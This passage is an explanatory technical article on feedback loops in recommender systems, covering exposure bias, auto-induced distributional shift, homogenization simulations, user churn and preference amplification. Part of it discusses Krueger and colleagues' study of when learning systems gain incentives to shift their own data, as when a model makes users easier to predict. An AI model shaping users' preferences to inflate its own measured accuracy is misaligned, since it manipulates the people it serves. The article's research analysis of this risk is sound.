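# Feedback loops in recommender systems: what supervised learning misses when it shapes its own data

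## How a recommender learns from clicks it helped to produce

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items from a large stock to show a particular user. The items may be posts, videos, songs, news stories, products or advertisements. The system usually estimates how likely the user is to respond to each item and puts the most likely ones at the top. It bases these estimates on a record of how users responded to earlier items. That record depends on what an earlier version of the system chose to show, so each version learns partly from the effects of the one before it. Engineers call this a feedback loop, meaning a cycle in which a model's outputs alter the data used to train its next version.

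### One turn of the cycle

The central part of a recommender is a click predictor, a model that uses descriptions of a user and an item to estimate the probability that the user will click the item. Engineers train it by supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples whose right answers are already known. These examples come from a log. Each time the platform shows an item to a user (an exposure), it records the user, the item and whether the user clicked. The log has no entry for items the platform did not show a user, so it doesn't record whether that user would have clicked them.

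Engineers fit the click predictor to this log and deploy it. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate items, estimates a click probability for each, sorts them by that probability and shows the top few. The user clicks some and ignores the rest. The system records those outcomes in the log, and the engineers later retrain the model, which means fitting it again on the log, which now includes those outcomes.

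Current systems still work much this way. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the feed of a network with over 1.2 billion members. A ranking model estimates how likely a member is to take each of several actions on a post, such as a like, comment, share or "long dwell" (staying on the post beyond a set time). A weighted sum of these estimates orders the posts, and some business rules then adjust the list. The training examples are past exposures, labelled with what the member did. For the older ranking model, the training data included a random tenth of the exposures without a click. Its training began with three weeks of feed data, and new data was added every day.

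Its replacement, Feed SR, is a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that processes up to 1,000 items recently shown to a member, along with the member's reactions. It is also updated daily. In randomized tests on live users, it raised time spent by 2.10% over the older model, and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. Those figures exclude the daily updates, which brought further gains on the platform's own measures in early tests on a small share of traffic.

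The documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its For You feed lists fifteen actions that the ranking model predicts. Besides likes, replies, reposts and clicks, it includes unwelcome ones such as muting, blocking or reporting an author. The score of a post is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{actions}} \text{weight} \times P(\text{action}),$$

with negative weights on the unwelcome actions, and the feed shows the posts with the highest scores after a few adjustments, for instance against too many posts by one author. As for retraining, xAI, the company whose Grok model supplied the design, reports in its notes on *Phoenix*, the ranking model in that code, that the production version trains continuously on real-time data.

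The term "click predictor" simplifies things, since real systems predict a dozen or more responses, including likes and blocks. The simplification is harmless for most purposes, because a user must be shown an item before they can like or block it, just as with a click.

### What the training assumes

Write $x$ for the description of a user and an item, $y$ for the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none), and $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's estimate of the click probability, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the model. A standard measure of error on one example, and the one that LinkedIn uses, is the binary cross-entropy loss:

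$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) = -\big[\,y \log f_\theta(x) + (1-y)\log(1-f_\theta(x))\,\big].$$

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what in fact happened, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training searches for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples in the log:

$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

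Suppose the platform showed one item to similar users 1,000 times, and the log records 50 clicks. Estimating a 5% chance of a click each time gives an average loss of about 0.199, while estimating 10% gives about 0.215. The single estimate with the lowest average loss is 5%, which is the item's click-through rate (clicks divided by times shown).

Nobody needs a model of last week's clicks for its own sake, though. The average over the log is useful because it approximates the expected loss on examples still to come,

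$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

where $P$ is the probability distribution that generates the examples. The approximation rests on the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short. "Identically distributed" means that every example, past or future, is a draw from the same $P$. "Independent" means that the outcome of one draw has no bearing on another. Granted both, the average over a growing log approaches the expected loss. Note where $\theta$ appears in the formula: inside the loss, and nowhere in $P$. On paper, no choice of model can change the source of the examples.

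A deployed recommender violates both halves of the assumption. What a user sees today depends on what that user clicked yesterday, and the model fitted in March selects the items whose clicks become the data for April. Some of this dependence appears within minutes. Hertel and colleagues found that a member who lingers on the first post of a session is more likely to linger on the next ones too. They had to shuffle the posts within each session during training because the model otherwise relied on outcomes that would not yet be available in live use.

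People who ran advertising systems described the larger problem early. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) discusses ad placement on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In the basic auction it describes, an ad's rank depends on the advertiser's bid multiplied by an estimated click probability, so the estimate helps determine which ads appear and therefore which can receive clicks. Over time, users who see irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads or switch to a competitor, advertisers revise their bids, and the data for training later models change.

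Bottou and colleagues called the premise that one page view does not affect another the "isolation assumption", by analogy with isolated systems in thermodynamics. They kept it for most of their methods because linking every page ever served into one chain of causes would reduce the site's whole history to a single data point. They warned that the assumption holds only up to a point, and advised operators to watch additional measures, such as human ratings of ad relevance, for signs that it was failing. These signs take a few weeks to become measurable because, although a search engine serves thousands of pages a second, each page adds only a little to one user's satisfaction or annoyance.

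In 2015, Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that feedback loops are among the things that make machine learning systems hard to maintain in the long run. In what they called a direct loop, a model influences which data it will later be trained on. They noted that engineers commonly use ordinary supervised learning in this situation, although the theoretically correct choice would be a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries uncertain options to learn about them. Bandit algorithms did not necessarily scale to the number of options in real products. In a hidden loop, two separate systems affect each other through the world. For example, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them, and improving either system changes the clicks the other receives.

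Sculley and colleagues also observed that loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when engineers rarely update a model. Daily or continuous retraining shortens the delay before a model's choices affect its training data, but it doesn't shorten the weeks that users take to grow bored, leave or change their habits.

### Shift that happens anyway, and shift that the system causes

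A change over time in the distribution $P$ is a distribution shift. Since $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, the change can sit in either factor. Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, that is, in which inputs occur; for a recommender this mostly means a change in which users are present. Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$: the same user meets the same kind of item and has a different chance of clicking it. (The vocabulary is not uniform. "Concept drift" often serves as a name for any change in the distribution, as it does in Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works.)

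Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use news to illustrate covariate shift and concept shift. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which is covariate shift. For concept shift, they cite the finding that people who have seen a fake news story rate it as more accurate afterwards, and infer that these people will presumably also take more interest in similar stories. This inference is plausible, but the finding is about belief rather than clicks.

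Neither definition specifies a cause. A shopping site that trains its model in August will have customers looking for winter coats in November, whatever it recommended in between. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. They distinguish such cases from auto-induced distributional shift, which the learning system's own outputs cause. Fybish and Susnjak make the same distinction between exogenous and endogenous shift, and the theory of performative prediction deals with the endogenous kind.

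Retraining on fresh November data lets a model catch up with a seasonal change, because winter arrives regardless of what the model does. But if the model itself changed the data, the retrained version may change them again once it is deployed.

Auto-induced shift can be good or bad, depending on whether it serves the designers' goal. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. When a driver brakes in response and avoids the collision, the prediction turns out false, and the data contain fewer crashes, as the designers intended. A news recommender that makes its readers more extreme also changes its data, but not in a way that serves its designers' goal.

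A recommender can become more accurate at predicting clicks because the model has improved or because its users have become easier to predict, and the accuracy figure is the same either way. This problem led Krueger and colleagues to test when a learning system acquires an incentive to shift the distribution of its own data.

### How a recommendation reaches the next data set

A recommender's outputs can change the data by changing which items users see, which users stay, and what users want.

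The choice of items determines which user-item pairs enter the log. Formally, this is also a change in $P(x)$, but it can occur even if the users and their tastes stay the same. The choice also affects the model's inputs. At LinkedIn, measures of a post's popularity improve the prediction of long dwells by 2.5% on a standard metric of ranking accuracy. A post gathers likes and comments only where members see it, so an earlier ranking affects a later one through these popularity measures as well as through the training examples.

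Users who find little of interest visit less often or leave, so they contribute fewer training examples or none. Fybish and Susnjak note that in extreme cases a whole group can vanish from the training data. Hertel and colleagues report that highly active members dominate LinkedIn's daily data, but have so far seen no evidence that daily updating makes the model worse for members who visit less often.

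A preference shift is a change in what a user wants. It shows up in the log as concept shift, but concept shift can have other causes. A person who likes gardening as much as before may click fewer gardening posts because the posts now appear lower on the page, or because ten in one week were enough.

An invented example shows how easily these changes can be confused. A platform with 1,000 users shows each of them ten gardening posts a week. The 200 keen gardeners among them click 20% of theirs, and the other 800 users click 5%. Some weeks later, the number of gardening clicks has halved.

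| What changed | Exposures | Clicks | Click-through rate | Gardeners' click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting week) | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 20% |
| The platform shows half as many gardening posts | 5,000 | 400 | 8% | 20% |
| The gardeners leave | 8,000 | 400 | 5% | none left |
| Everyone clicks half as readily | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 10% |

Clicks on gardening items can fall because the platform shows fewer of them, because gardeners leave, or because the gardeners who stay click less. Dividing clicks by exposures identifies the first case, and following the same people from week to week separates the other two. Neither method shows why gardeners left, which may be because the feed had grown dull or because summer was over. To find out, an analyst would need to know what the same people would have done with different recommendations, and a log from a single deployed system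 does not normally contain that information.

On a real platform, one change also leads to another. If the model underestimates the appeal of gardening posts, it shows fewer of them. Gardeners then have less reason to come back, and those who do spend their time on something else. Exposure changes first, before any user has left or changed their mind.

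## How past recommendations decide which data are collected

A platform has two items, A and B. Anyone who sees either one clicks it with a fixed probability of 0.1. Item B has a long record, so the platform's estimate of its click probability is very close to 0.1. Item A is new, so the platform shows it ten times to form an estimate, and from then on always shows whichever item has the higher estimate.

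If items A and B are each clicked by 10% of the people who see them, the chance that the first ten people shown A all ignore it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The ranker then estimates A's click rate as zero and shows B instead. New clicks on B keep confirming B's estimate, while A's stays at zero because nobody sees A again. Nightly retraining doesn't help, since the new data concern only B. More than a third of new items would stop being shown through bad luck alone, although they are as good as the items that replace them.

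The effect of a lucky start does not last as long. If A gets two or more clicks in its first ten showings (a chance of about 26%), its estimate is at least 0.2, so the ranker shows A instead of B, and the further showings pull the estimate back towards 0.1. The loop therefore corrects overestimates but preserves underestimates. Even an item with a true click probability of 0.2, twice that of B, has an 11% chance of getting no clicks in ten showings and not being shown again. A trial of 30 showings would cut the chance that this better item's estimate ends up below 0.1 to about 4%. For A the chance would still be about 41%, because one or two clicks in 30 showings would also leave it behind B. A platform with thousands of new items would also have to run the longer trial for each of them.

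Real click predictors are less crude. A cautious one might start every item with one imaginary click in ten imaginary showings, which would put A at 1/20, or 0.05, still below B. Predictors also use data from other items, so a new gardening post starts with an estimate based on earlier gardening posts. This can raise the estimate for a post that got few clicks by chance, but if the early posts got few clicks by chance, it can also lower the estimates for later ones.

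De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this problem exposure bias. A missing click may mean that the user never saw the item, not that they weren't interested. They distinguish this from selection bias, which comes from users' choices about what to rate or click. For instance, people who rate a film are not a random sample of those who would have an opinion on it.

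### Position and popularity

Exposure is also a matter of degree, because people click more on items near the top of a list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) approximates this effect by multiplying an item's appeal by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is its position. The factor is 1 in first place, about 0.28 in fifth and 0.16 in tenth. If click-through rates follow this curve, an item that 10% of users click in first place gets clicks from only 2.8% in fifth. A click predictor that ignores position will attribute the difference to the item. A low estimate puts the item in fifth place, and the low click-through rate it gets there then seems to justify the estimate.

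Popular items benefit from the same process. Suppose a log holds $|D|$ interactions, and let $\bar P$ be the average popularity of the items in them. If users then accept $K$ recommendations whose average popularity is higher by $\theta$, the new average is

$$\bar P' = \frac{|D|\,\bar P + K(\bar P + \theta)}{|D| + K} = \bar P + \frac{K\theta}{|D| + K}.$$

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) use this formula in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* to argue that popularity bias reinforces itself, because the data tilt towards popular items, the next model learns from those data, and its recommendations tilt further. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion requires $\theta$ to be positive in every round, which they assume. Whether $\theta$ is positive depends on the algorithm. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) reviews simulations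 in which some algorithms reinforced popularity bias over time and others reduced it.

Mansoury and colleagues also simulated the loop on MovieLens 1M, which contains about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained an algorithm, gave every user a list, simulated the user's pick from it, with higher-ranked films more likely to be chosen, and added the pick to the user's record with a simulated rating. They tried three algorithms: one that recommends the most popular unseen films, one that looks for users with similar ratings, and BPR, which learns a personal ranking from past choices. Under all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list shrank, most clearly under BPR, which had started with a fairly wide selection.

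The genre profiles of men and women in the data also grew more alike. Women, who supplied about a quarter of the ratings, moved further from their starting profiles than men did. Mansoury and colleagues stress that this is a change in how the system represents users' tastes, which may themselves be unchanged. The result is also partly due to the simulation's design, because simulated users pick by rank alone, while real users are more likely to resist bad suggestions. A simulated woman whose earlier ratings show no interest in war films will still take one if it comes top of her list.

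### Why old logs favour old models

Before engineers deploy a new model, they usually test it offline. They hold back part of the log, have the model rank items for each user, and count how often the items the user clicked appear near the top. But users could only click items that the old model showed them.

An old model might show 100 people a thriller and get 10 clicks, when a new model would have shown them a documentary and gotten 20. The log would contain only the 10 clicks on the thriller. A copy of the old model would match all of them and the new model would match none, even though the new model would have doubled the clicks.

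According to *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (2015), offline tests tend to overestimate algorithms that resemble the one in production and underestimate those that are very different. Special offers made during the period the log covers can also bias the tests. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites an earlier study that checked the problem against data from randomly chosen recommendations and found a strong correlation between the deployed model and new models trained or evaluated on the deployed model's data.

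Past recommendations also affect the data used in academic research. Chaney and colleagues point out that MovieLens is a working website that recommends films by collaborative filtering (using the behaviour of similar users or the pattern of past choices), so algorithms of that type will probably do well on its public data. Douban, a Chinese platform, has popularity features, so they expect its data to favour algorithms that take popularity into account. They predicted these advantages from the mechanism and didn't measure their size. Reweighting the log by propensity, the probability that the deployed system showed a given item to a given user, can offset some of the bias if someone recorded the propensities.

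### A simulated platform where tastes never change

Chaney and colleagues studied the loop on its own by simulating users whose preferences stay fixed. They gave each of 100 users preferences over 20 attributes, and gave each item a set of attributes. Users get more utility from items that better match their preferences. They know most of this utility in advance (98% on average) and discover the rest by consuming the item. The platform has to infer all of this utility from users' behaviour.

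Ten new items arrive in each interval. Each user then consumes exactly one item they have not consumed before. This is the item with the highest product of known utility and the position factor $n^{-0.8}$. Some new items appear among the recommendations to represent items that people find by other routes.

Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ranking the items:

- popularity, which ranks items by total past consumption;
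- content filtering, which matches item attributes to a learned profile of the user;
- matrix factorization, which infers hidden traits of users and items from the pattern of past choices;
- social filtering, which relies on what a user's connections consumed;
- random order;
- an ideal ranking by true utility, which no real platform could produce.

They ran each one under two training schedules. In the first, the platform showed only new items for 50 intervals, trained the algorithm once, and used it for 50 more. In the second, the start-up lasted ten intervals, and the platform then retrained the algorithm on all past data in each of the remaining 90. All results are averages over ten random seeds. (The paper also gives the length of a run as 1,000 intervals. Both schedules add up to 100, which at ten items per interval makes 1,000 items, so the larger figure is probably a slip.)

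The main outcome was homogenization, the extent to which users consume the same items. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the algorithm, and calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had consumed divided by the number at least one had consumed. Two users with 50 items each and 10 in common have an index of 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so they compared the result with that for the same pairs under the ideal ranking.

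After a single training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal ranking, then gradually returned to its level. With repeated training, every algorithm except random order raised the overlap between users above the ideal level, and the gap kept growing over the cycles. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random instead, popularity ranking homogenized them most, followed by matrix factorization and social filtering, which had similar effects. Content filtering homogenized them least, but still more than the ideal ranking did.

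The paper's results on utility are weaker than its title implies. The extra homogenization brought no corresponding gain in utility. For every algorithm, users who got less utility than under the ideal ranking generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. This correlation across users is consistent with the algorithms pushing people with unusual tastes towards majority choices. It doesn't prove that the overlap caused the loss, since an algorithm that estimates a user's preferences poorly could produce both.

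Chaney and colleagues measured concentration across items with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get equal consumption and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. They found that the loop amplified each algorithm's effect on how consumption was distributed. Homogenization didn't determine how unequal consumption became, since matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users to a comparable degree, but matrix factorization left consumption more unequal. *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems* (2020) also claims that dynamic training leads to more unequal consumption than static training.

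Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) repeated the homogenization study with T-RECS, a general simulation package. They worked from the published description without asking for the original code, and ran 100 steps with 400 trials per algorithm instead of the original ten. Their results were similar but not identical. Homogenization was much greater under repeated training. After a single training, it jumped for most algorithms and then fell or grew more slowly, and random order stayed close to the ideal ranking. They don't report results on utility or concentration across items, so only the original simulation supports those findings.

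The agreement is also weaker evidence than one might expect from 400 trials. The original paper did not specify, for example, whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first appearance. Lucherini and colleagues found that such details mattered, tried many readings, and chose the one whose results came closest to the original. They also used a different matrix factorization model. The replication shows that the effect can be reproduced under a reasonable reading of the paper, though perhaps not under every one.

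They then added producers who shift towards whatever attracted users in the previous step. Each producer's range narrowed over time under all the ranking methods, most under popularity and social filtering. It also narrowed under random recommendations, so producers' response to demand was enough to cause the narrowing. On a platform where this happens, later logs lack some kinds of item because nobody makes them any more.

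### Real purchase histories and monthly retraining

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) based their simulation on real records instead of invented users. One dataset contained purchase histories volunteered by Amazon customers, with 1,021 users and 1,448 items after filtering. The other came from the music service Last.fm, with 366 users and 9,254 artists. They used the first six months of data to fit and test eight recommendation algorithms, then ran the simulation for 24 monthly epochs, retraining the algorithms after each one.

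Barlacchi and colleagues mainly varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user takes an item from the recommender's top 20 rather than from a set of items the user already knows or might find by chance. They tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each configuration five times.

On Amazon, higher adoption concentrated demand. The effect was strongest with SpectralCF, an algorithm that detects large-scale patterns in the network of users and items. With it, the Gini coefficient across all purchases rose from 0.71 at an adoption rate of 0 to 0.95 at a rate of 1. In one example with this algorithm, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. For SpectralCF and two other algorithms, the average overlap between users' purchases more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption.

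The effects were milder in the music data. The collective Gini coefficient changed little with adoption, and for most algorithms it was highest at intermediate adoption rates. Overlap between users rose by at most about 15%. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those in a user's history, slightly reduced the overlap and sent new listeners to lesser-known artists.

In the accuracy tests before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7% of the Amazon items, or about 25. The other two algorithms with the steepest rise in concentration had the next lowest coverage, at 4% and 7%, while the remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57% of the items and did little harm. Much of the rise to 0.95 on Amazon may therefore have occurred because SpectralCF recommended very few items from the start. Barlacchi and colleagues didn't include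 a run in which the algorithms were trained only once, so they can't separate this from the effect of retraining.

Whether recommendations seem to broaden a user's habits depends on the comparison. Barlacchi and colleagues computed a Gini coefficient over how often each user had consumed each item in their own history, with lower values meaning more even consumption. At any fixed adoption rate, this coefficient rose month after month, so individual consumption became less even over time. After 24 months, however, the coefficient was lower at higher adoption rates, sharply so on Last.fm and slightly on Amazon, where a few algorithms showed a small bump at middling rates. This second comparison suggests that recommendations broadened people's habits. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) had drawn that conclusion from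 Amazon data.

Both can be true at once. In an invented example, the coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.6 over two years at a low adoption rate, and from 0.4 to 0.5 at a high one. Diversity falls at both rates, but someone who compares only the final values would conclude that recommendations diversify consumption, because the coefficient is lower at the high rate.

The decline in diversity also occurs at an adoption rate of 0, where no simulated user takes a recommendation, so something other than the feedback loop must produce it there. Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far when they attribute the decline to the loop and call the apparent gain in diversity illusory. The measure itself may contribute to the decline, because a history with one purchase of each item has a coefficient of zero, which can only rise once repeat purchases begin. The rule for independent choices may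 also contribute, because it favours items that are already popular or familiar. Comparing adoption rates tells us more about the effect of recommendations, and it shows that they make individual consumption somewhat more even. This doesn't always mean that users explore more. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, they mostly spread their listening more evenly over artists they already played.

These simulations also make strong assumptions about people. Chaney's users have fixed tastes, consume one item per interval and are nearly certain what they will like. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, all users have the same fixed adoption rate. A user who follows the recommender picks from its list in proportion to its scores. A user who doesn't follow it picks from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% unfamiliar items. The formula for this choice includes an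 item's popularity but not how well the item suits the user. Because popularity is recalculated from simulated purchases, recommendations can influence even choices made without following the recommender. Only Chaney's simulation cleanly demonstrates that a loop can arise without any change in what users want.

### Users who leave

Unlike real users, these simulated users cannot leave because of bad recommendations. Chaney's 100 users return in every interval, and Barlacchi's users make as many purchases each day as their real counterparts did.

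When people whom a recommender serves badly stop using it, the model looks better. Suppose it finds something suitable for 80% of one group and 40% of another, with 500 people in each. Its average success rate is 60%. If half of the second group leaves, the average among those who remain rises to 67%, although the model hasn't changed. This is covariate shift caused by the recommender. The next model also has less data on the group that the old one served badly, a spiral that De Pasquale and colleagues describe.

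They illustrate this with a platform of 1,000 users, 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. In each round, a member of Group 1 has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and a member of Group 2 has a 50% chance. Anyone who doesn't receive one leaves and is replaced by a newcomer. If Group 1 makes up 30% of users at the start of a round, each newcomer has a 30% chance of belonging to it. Group 1 therefore shrinks to about 470 members after one round and about 260 after ten, and it keeps shrinking.

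The result depends mostly on the assumption about newcomers. If equal numbers came from each group, Group 1 would settle at about 455 members, because the departure rates differ only slightly. The example is therefore most relevant to platforms that grow through friends and word of mouth.

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models users who arrive at a steady rate and leave with probability $(1-q)(1-e)$ in each period. Here $q$ is the quality of the recommendations, which a platform might measure by click-through rate, and $e$ is a user's own tendency to stay, which the platform can't observe. Half of the arrivals belong to a segment with $q = 0.75$ and half to a segment with $q = 0.25$. In the simplest case, $e$ is also either 0.75 or 0.25, independently of the segment.

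Arriving users get an average quality of 0.5. But well-served users stay longer, so once arrivals and departures balance, they make up three quarters of the users present, and the measured average is 0.625. On a platform that started empty, the average would rise from 0.5 to 0.625 without any improvement to the algorithm.

Ma then considers a new algorithm that helps the badly served segment a great deal and slightly harms the other. With 1,000 arrivals per period, his formulas give these values:

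| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first period | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality for the well-served segment | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Quality for the badly served segment | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average over arrivals | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Well-served segment's share of users | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Average over users present | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
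| Users present | 7,111 | 7,111 | 6,862 |

In a one-period test, the new algorithm appears to improve quality and reduce departures. In Ma's simulation, the number of users rises for two periods and then declines, falling below its old level only in the seventh period. Average quality also falls in the long run, but this is misleading because the average new user still gets better recommendations than before. The platform loses some very loyal users in the well-served segment, who would have stayed a long time but leave sooner after a small drop in quality. Average quality across current users therefore depends on both how good the recommendations are and which users have stayed.

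These are conceptual models, and Ma didn't fit his to data from a real platform. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) reviews models that make other assumptions about when users leave. Some give users a fixed probability of leaving, and some make it depend on the quality of the last recommendation. Others describe people who stay longer than they intended and regret it, so a user who keeps appearing in the log hasn't necessarily been served well.

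*Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) models a platform that can lose both users and creators. Users leave when the recommended content is too far from their interests, and creators leave when too few people see their work. Always matching users with their favourite creators maximizes engagement in the current round, but it can leave other creators with so few viewers that they quit. The platform can then lose the users who would have needed those creators later.

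## How recommendations can change what users want

A recommender can narrow what people see without changing what they like, as the simulations with fixed tastes showed. But tastes change, and recommendations may be part of the reason. Someone who never cared about gardening may watch three gardening videos because they came up first, and be looking for more a month later. Researchers model this by treating a preference as a quantity that changes whenever the user encounters an item. Where the preference ends up depends mostly on how the researchers assume it changes.

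### Interest that grows with clicks

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in an item at step $t$ as a number $\mu_t$, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. In their simulations, the chance of a click is the sigmoid of interest, $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t})$, so zero interest means a 50% chance. If the user is shown an item and clicks, their interest in it rises; if they don't click, it falls. Interest in items the user isn't shown stays the same.

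In the simplest version of the model, each showing changes interest by a fixed rule:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b.$$

Repeated showings can turn a small difference in interest into a large one. Suppose a user's interest starts at 0.2 and grows by 5% with each showing, with no constant term ($k = 0.05$, $b = 0$). After 50 showings it is $0.2 \times 1.05^{50}$, or about 2.3, and the chance of a click has risen from 55% to about 91%. For a user who starts at −0.2, the chance falls from 45% to about 9%.

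With $k = -0.05$ and $b = 0.01$, the same formula instead makes interest settle at $-b/k = 0.2$ wherever it starts. The runaway therefore depends on the sign of $k$, which determines whether a showing pushes interest away from its resting level or back towards it.

Jiang and colleagues call interest weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting point passes every bound sooner or later, even if it comes back in between. They call it strongly degenerate if the distance passes every bound and stays beyond it:

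$$\text{weak: } \limsup_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\| = \infty, \qquad \text{strong: } \lim_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\| = \infty.$$

They prove a theorem about each, assuming that the platform keeps showing an item forever and that interest in it moves partly by chance. Weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. For any range, there is then a small but fixed chance that a run of moves in one direction takes interest outside it. With endless showings, such a run is certain to happen, just as someone who keeps tossing a coin will eventually get 20 heads in a row.

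Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest is limited in size and that, far from zero, changes move interest further out by at least some fixed amount on average. Once interest is far enough out, it has a better than even chance of never coming back. If it does come back, it will move far out again, and eventually it will stay out for good.

Jiang and colleagues describe their conditions as very mild. That is fair for weak degeneracy, but weak degeneracy is a limited result. It includes interest that tends to return to its old level, as long as chance can always push it a little further out. Such interest will eventually reach any given level, but this may take longer than a human lifetime. Only strong degeneracy means that interest runs away, and they had to assume an outward push to prove it.

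Their click rule creates that push for some items. If a click adds $\delta$ to interest and a showing without a click subtracts $\delta$, the average change per showing is $\delta(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the chance of a click. When $\delta$ is positive, this is about $0.1\,\delta$ at an interest of 0.2 and $0.82\,\delta$ at 2.3, so the push gets stronger as interest grows.

### How the choice of recommender affects the speed

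Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and 100 items, five of which the recommender showed at each step. They drew a separate $\delta$ for each item at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps and 30 runs. From the fastest drift to the slowest, these were:

- the optimal oracle, which knows every item's $\delta$ and shows the five highest;
- the oracle, which knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five items with the highest interest;
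- Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that draws a plausible click rate for each item, given the data so far, and shows the items with the highest draws;
- UCB (upper confidence bound), a bandit algorithm that gives a bonus to items it knows little about and tries every new item first;
- random choice.

Under all of them except random choice, both the showings and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

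Jiang and colleagues also state that interest in every item runs to an extreme in this simulation. That can't be right for the roughly half of items with a negative $\delta$, because clicking on these lowers interest and brings it back towards zero. The narrowing doesn't depend on this claim, since recommenders that optimize for clicks end up recommending items for which clicks raise interest.

An accurate model speeds up the drift because it finds what the user already likes. The user clicks on those items, the clicks raise the user's interest in them, and the higher interest keeps them at the top of the ranking. A less accurate model would show some items that the user ignores. The oracle still causes slower drift than the optimal oracle because the user's current favourite isn't always the item in which interest grows fastest.

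For the same reason, exploration can speed up or slow the drift. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the oracle's scores, interests drifted faster, because some fast-growing items got into the top five by chance and clicks then kept them there. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift by spreading recommendations over more items. Even choosing items at random didn't stop the drift, because each of the 100 items was still shown once every 20 steps on average.

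In this model, the drift stops only if the platform limits how often it shows each item. With five slots per step and a limit of 100 showings per item, the platform uses up one item every 20 steps, so its stock must grow in proportion to time. In runs of 10,000 steps, interests drifted under both oracles however fast the stock grew. Thompson sampling stopped the drift only when the stock grew in proportion to time. Random choice stopped it with slower growth, and UCB very nearly did.

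Adding new items over time helps here partly because the model treats all items as unrelated. On a real platform, a new gardening video probably reinforces the same interest as the last one, so new items would have to be of a different kind to help.

### When items share features

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) criticizes Jiang's model for treating items as unrelated, since recommenders work by generalizing from one item to similar ones. The paper instead models a system based on matrix factorization, which describes each item by a vector of features $x$ and keeps an estimate $u$ of how much the user values each feature. An item's score is $s = u^\top x$, and the predicted chance that the user will like it is $\sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The system picks items at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta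 s}$, so with a large $\beta$ it nearly always shows the few highest-scoring items.

Kalimeris and colleagues assume that users react more strongly than predicted, in whichever direction the prediction leans. The true chance of liking an item is

$$\pi(x) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2},$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence, and $\alpha$ is the smaller of $\sigma(s)$ and $1-\sigma(s)$. The extra term fades at high and low scores, because people with firm opinions have little left to reinforce.

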